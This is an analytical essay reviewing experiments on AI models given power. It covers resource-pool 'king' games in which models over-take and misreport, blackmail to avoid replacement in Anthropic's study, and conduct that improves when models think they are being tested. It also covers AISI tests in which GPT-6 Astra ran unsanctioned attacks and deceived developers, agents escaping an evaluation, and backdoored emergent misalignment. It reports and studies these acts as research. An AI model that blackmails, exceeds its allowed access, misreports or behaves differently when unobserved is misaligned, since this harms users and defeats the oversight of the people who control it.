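| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The effect of new options is clearest in GPT-5. As boss, it took about $30 in every round, the most it could, while the workers took about $9 each. The pool survived because the total stayed just under half. When GPT-5 was king and had no limit, the pool collapsed after an average of 3.8 rounds. The peasants also contributed to the collapse. They took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in 64 per cent of their decisions, compared with 8 per cent for the workers. In their written reasoning, they often treated cooperation as futile when the king could take everything.

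Many of the kings also failed to serve their own interests. If each peasant takes $12, $84 is left. A king who takes all of it earns 28 points and ends the game. A king who takes $24 earns 23 points and lets the pool recover fully, so he could do this for eleven rounds, empty the pool in the twelfth and earn 281 points in total. GPT-4o-mini took an average of $72.60 in the first round, and every run collapsed immediately. The models did not follow the better policy as kings, even though all six chose it at least 92 per cent of the time when Borah simply asked them to pick between grabbing and a sustainable strategy.

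GPT-4o's kings were much more restrained for eleven rounds, taking roughly $15 to $20 each time, but they took about $75 in the last round, explaining that the pool no longer needed to recover. At that point, every further $3 gained the king a quarter of a point and took a combined 2.25 points from the peasants. A king who valued the peasants' points at more than a ninth of his own would have left the money alone. The restraint of the first eleven rounds had given no sign that GPT-4o's kings valued the peasants' points so little.

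The peasants were also played by GPT-4o, had the same incentive in the last round and gave the same reason for changing strategy. But over the whole game they took more than an equal share in only 0.6 per cent of their decisions. Position therefore seems to have affected how GPT-4o played as well as how much it could take.

When kings could misreport the pool, they did so in 108 of 115 rounds, and GPT-4o did in all of its 40. Most understated the amount, which encourages peasants to take less. That leaves more for the king, but it also protects the pool, so kings may have made some of the false reports for a better reason than greed.

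To test whether the models were imitating kings in literature, Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with "Agent D" and "Agent A" for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The results barely changed, so the word "king" was evidently not what made GPT-4o-mini greedy, although a model could still have learned from human writing how someone in that position behaves.

Borah also compares the models with nineteen human kings, who took $18.16 on average. GPT-4o took $17.40 in its first round. The humans played only one round, so they had no later rounds to protect, which makes the greedier models look even worse. But Borah gives $13.41 as the amount human peasants left in the pool, and three peasants who can each take at most $30 must leave at least $30, so the comparison contains an error somewhere.

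### Managers, pay and secrecy

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a game played by a group of five agents. Each agent receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a common fund, which grows by 60 per cent before the group divides it equally. One agent is a king, who can take money but can't punish anyone. A manager can see what each agent contributed and can spend tokens to raise or cut another agent's earnings.

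Grok 3 contributed in only 16 per cent of its turns without a manager and in all of them with one. Most of the improvement may have come from exchanging messages, because the groups with managers could also do this, and messages alone raised Grok's rate to 95 per cent in another of the experiments. The improvement therefore may not show that Grok resembles a subordinate who behaves well only under supervision.

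When the manager's job came with a salary, more models competed for it by offering private deals, such as rewards in return for votes. Without a salary, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Plus did so. With a salary of five tokens a round, Qwen's rate rose from 12 to 26 offers per hundred turns, and three other models began to make offers, though less often. GPT-4o made none in either case.

Secrecy had a smaller effect. When everyone could see the manager's punishments, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok kept all their promises about contributions. When punishments were anonymous, they broke between 2 and 4.3 per cent of them. DeepSeek V3 broke none in either condition, and Qwen broke about 21 per cent in both. With five runs per condition and no margins of error, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

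Some groups had a permanent manager whom nobody could remove, the closest any of these experiments comes to secure power. This did no visible harm. Groups cooperated most under permanent managers, less under elected ones and least when the job rotated. But the researchers measured whether agents contributed, and a harsh manager might get more contributions than a fair one.

Elections did little to restrain managers. Groups made up of copies of one model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48. Copies that opposed the manager split their votes among several challengers, so the manager won with the largest share. This gives some support to the worry that a government of copies would lack insiders able to remove a bad leader, although the cause here was vote splitting rather than a shared flaw.

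The prompts told every agent to maximise its own earnings. A model that trades favours for votes under that instruction is partly doing as it was told, so its conduct is weak evidence of what it would do if asked to serve the group.

In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) gave models the powers and duties of institutions such as a treasury or a parliament, and had another model check the transcripts for abuses. They tested different templates for arranging authority. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rules seriously enough to count as a governance failure in 10 per cent of runs under a template that spread authority more widely and relied on collective oversight, and in 40 and 80 per cent of runs under two others. The templates have political labels ("socialist", "communist" and "US federal"), but they are stylised, so the results are not evidence about real countries.

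None of these experiments isolates the effect of secure power. The boss and the king differ in what they can take, but neither can lose the job. The peasants' behaviour also changes along with the king's powers. A better test would give a manager the task of serving the group, have the workers follow a fixed script, and vary only the chance that someone will remove the manager for misconduct.

### Threatened models and unguarded moments

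*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) describes experiments on models that might lose their positions. In the best-known experiment, a model working inside a fictional company learns that an engineer is about to replace it and that he is having an affair. According to Fortune (2025), the design meant the model could realistically only accept replacement or attempt blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the engineer in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

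The experiment shows that models from several companies could reason their way to serious misconduct without anyone asking them to. Its blackmail rates do not measure how often models would blackmail anyone in ordinary work, because a situation with only two ways out and incriminating facts within easy reach makes blackmail much more likely. When Anthropic published the study, it knew of no such case in real use.

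The programmer Simon Willison quotes a model's reasoning from a harsher scenario, in which the model could let a trapped executive die by cancelling an emergency call. The model described cancelling the call as strategically necessary to protect itself and the American interests it was supposed to serve. An AI can evidently act like a threatened ruler without appearing to panic.

Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This is close to the King Lear problem, since the model behaved far better when it thought it was being tested. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. A model that recognises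 a scenario as fiction may also see no reason to continue the plot.

The finding makes reassuring test results harder to interpret. In a later series of audits, Anthropic drew its main case studies from transcripts in which the model never said it was being evaluated, but acknowledged that this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness. Researchers may also struggle to tell whether a model's harmful action was deliberate or an ordinary mistake.

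### Long tasks and long conversations

Some AI systems stray from their instructions without gaining any power. In a technical report on this "goal drift", Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents one goal and then exposed them to competing ones over a long task. All the agents drifted more when the task was long and required them to adapt, and when the researchers deliberately put pressure on them. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, the fragments of words that models process.

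The researchers traced part of the drift to pattern-matching. As the record of a task grows, the agent becomes more likely to continue what it has been doing, even when the original instruction calls for something else. In some trials, an agent had to pursue another goal first in order to reach its assigned one. An agent in that position can make the same mistake as a revolutionary who keeps enlarging his army after his country is free. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which builds on the same work, also argues that pressure from an agent's context can undermine its goals.

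Long conversations can also change the character a model plays. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded the internal activity of several openly available models as they took on many personas. The personas differed mainly along a single direction, which the researchers named the Assistant Axis. One end corresponds to the helpful assistant that developers train a model to be. Pushing a model's activity away from that end made the model more likely to identify as someone else. A model that moved away without being pushed was more likely to behave in harmful or bizarre ways.

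The topic of a conversation mattered as well as its length. Conversations about the model's own nature, or with emotionally vulnerable users, tended to move the model away from the assistant persona, while programming tasks kept it close. The researchers could stabilise a model by preventing its activity from moving too far along the axis, a technique that Anthropic calls activation capping.

Neither kind of drift is much like a ruler's over decades in office, because the model's weights, its stored learning, stay the same and each new conversation starts afresh. The resemblance would be closer if an agent carried notes between tasks, because an early departure from its instructions could then influence everything that followed.

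### More capable successors

The clearest warning about growing capability comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It placed three OpenAI models in a simulated security exercise and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model completed a supply-chain attack, an attack through software that the victims rely on, against targets outside the exercise:

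| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet, so unclear instructions can't explain all of its behaviour.

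The increase does not necessarily mean that Astra was more willing to attack, because completing an attack also takes ability, and Astra has much more of it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a later test in which Astra took control of a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, and Sol in none. Suppose, for illustration, that both models had attempted a supply-chain attack in 40 per cent of runs. If about 16 per cent of Sol's attempts and 73 per cent of Astra's had succeeded, Sol would have completed an attack in 6.3 per cent of runs and Astra in 29.2 per cent. The models would then have shown equal restraint, and their results would have differed only because of skill.

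Ability is probably only part of the explanation, since AISI also found more unsanctioned attack activity of other kinds from Astra, and creating a fake account takes little skill. However, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the earlier models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated. Asking was an improvement, but it did little good when Astra accepted that reply as permission. AISI also warns that Astra may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

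OpenAI reports a more favourable result, saying that in its own evaluations Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be correct, because a model might break fewer rules in total but commit more violations of one serious kind, and AISI had removed safeguards that ordinary users would face. OpenAI also has an interest in the result, but to its credit, it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) within a week to explain which tests it had built after training, and to say that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

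This kind of misconduct also happens outside simulations. In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from one of OpenAI's internal security evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. AISI found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability, and has investigated an unsanctioned attack by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

Other comparisons show no steady trend. GPT-5 was a much worse king than the older GPT-4o, but Google's newer Gemini 3.1 Flash sustained the pool in all five of its runs as king. In the government simulations, Vedanta and Kumaraguru tested four sizes of the Qwen 3.5 model. Averaged across the three arrangements of authority, severe corruption occurred in 47 per cent of runs for the smallest model, then 73, 100 and 77 per cent as size increased. Their suggestion that sufficiently capable models can overwhelm good institutions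 seems doubtful, because the worst Qwen model was not the largest, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far more capable than any of the four, did much better.

### Goals altered by training

All the comparisons of position changed the model's circumstances but kept its weights the same. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues changed the weights instead. They gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers requests for programming help with code that has security flaws, without mentioning them. The training data contained nothing about politics, violence or AI. Afterwards the model gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans. Emergent misalignment is the name for this spread of bad conduct from a narrow task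 to many others.

A comparison model was trained on the same answers, but the user in its training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. That model did not become broadly misaligned. Apparently the first model had learned not only how to write bad code but also something about what sort of assistant secretly sabotages its users.

Changed goals and changed options need different remedies. A $30 limit was enough to make GPT-5 a tolerable boss instead of a ruinous one, without retraining. A similar limit might reduce the damage Betley's model could do, but that model's answers had changed even though it had gained no new options, and changing them back would take more training. Betley's experiment also differs from the game in which a program ran past its coin. The program carried a mistaken goal into a new setting, whereas training Betley's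 model on one task changed its conduct in settings the task never covered.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. It gave misaligned answers to other questions when the trigger was present and seemed normal otherwise. Of the models in these experiments, this one most resembles Yudkowsky's sincere revolutionary, because it would appear to have a good character in ordinary testing and reveal a bad one when circumstances changed. But the researchers planted the trigger themselves, and they did not show that gaining power would act as one.

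### Which explanation of rulers fits

New options explain more of this evidence than anything else. The difference between boss and king came largely from a limit on what one agent could take, and some of the difference between Sol and Astra must have come from what each could do. That favours the fixed-goals reading, in which the ruler wanted the same things all along, but it is not clear that GPT-5's goals stayed the same. Human judges classed its reasoning as considerate of the group in 80 per cent of a small sample when it was boss, 25 per cent when it was king, and none when it was a king who could misreport the pool. The models may have no settled attitude to the other players and may take one from the position they are given. People similarly revise their idea of fairness to suit the role they have been given.

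Insecurity explains some of the rest. The models that resorted to blackmail faced replacement, and GPT-5's peasants took more when a king had power over them. Both behaved somewhat like the officers Sudduth describes, who act now because they expect to be worse off later.

The explanation based on an evolved taste for power has the least support. If models had absorbed a strong version of that taste from human writing, GPT-4o and Gemini should have been greedier as kings. Betley and colleagues showed that an AI's goals can change, but training caused that change, not the experience of power.

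Researchers could test whether power can have that effect on a system that keeps learning. They could make a model king and keep training it on the peasants' ratings of its conduct, while letting it punish peasants who rated it badly. They could then return it to a group of equals, alongside a copy that had never ruled, and see whether the two still behaved alike.
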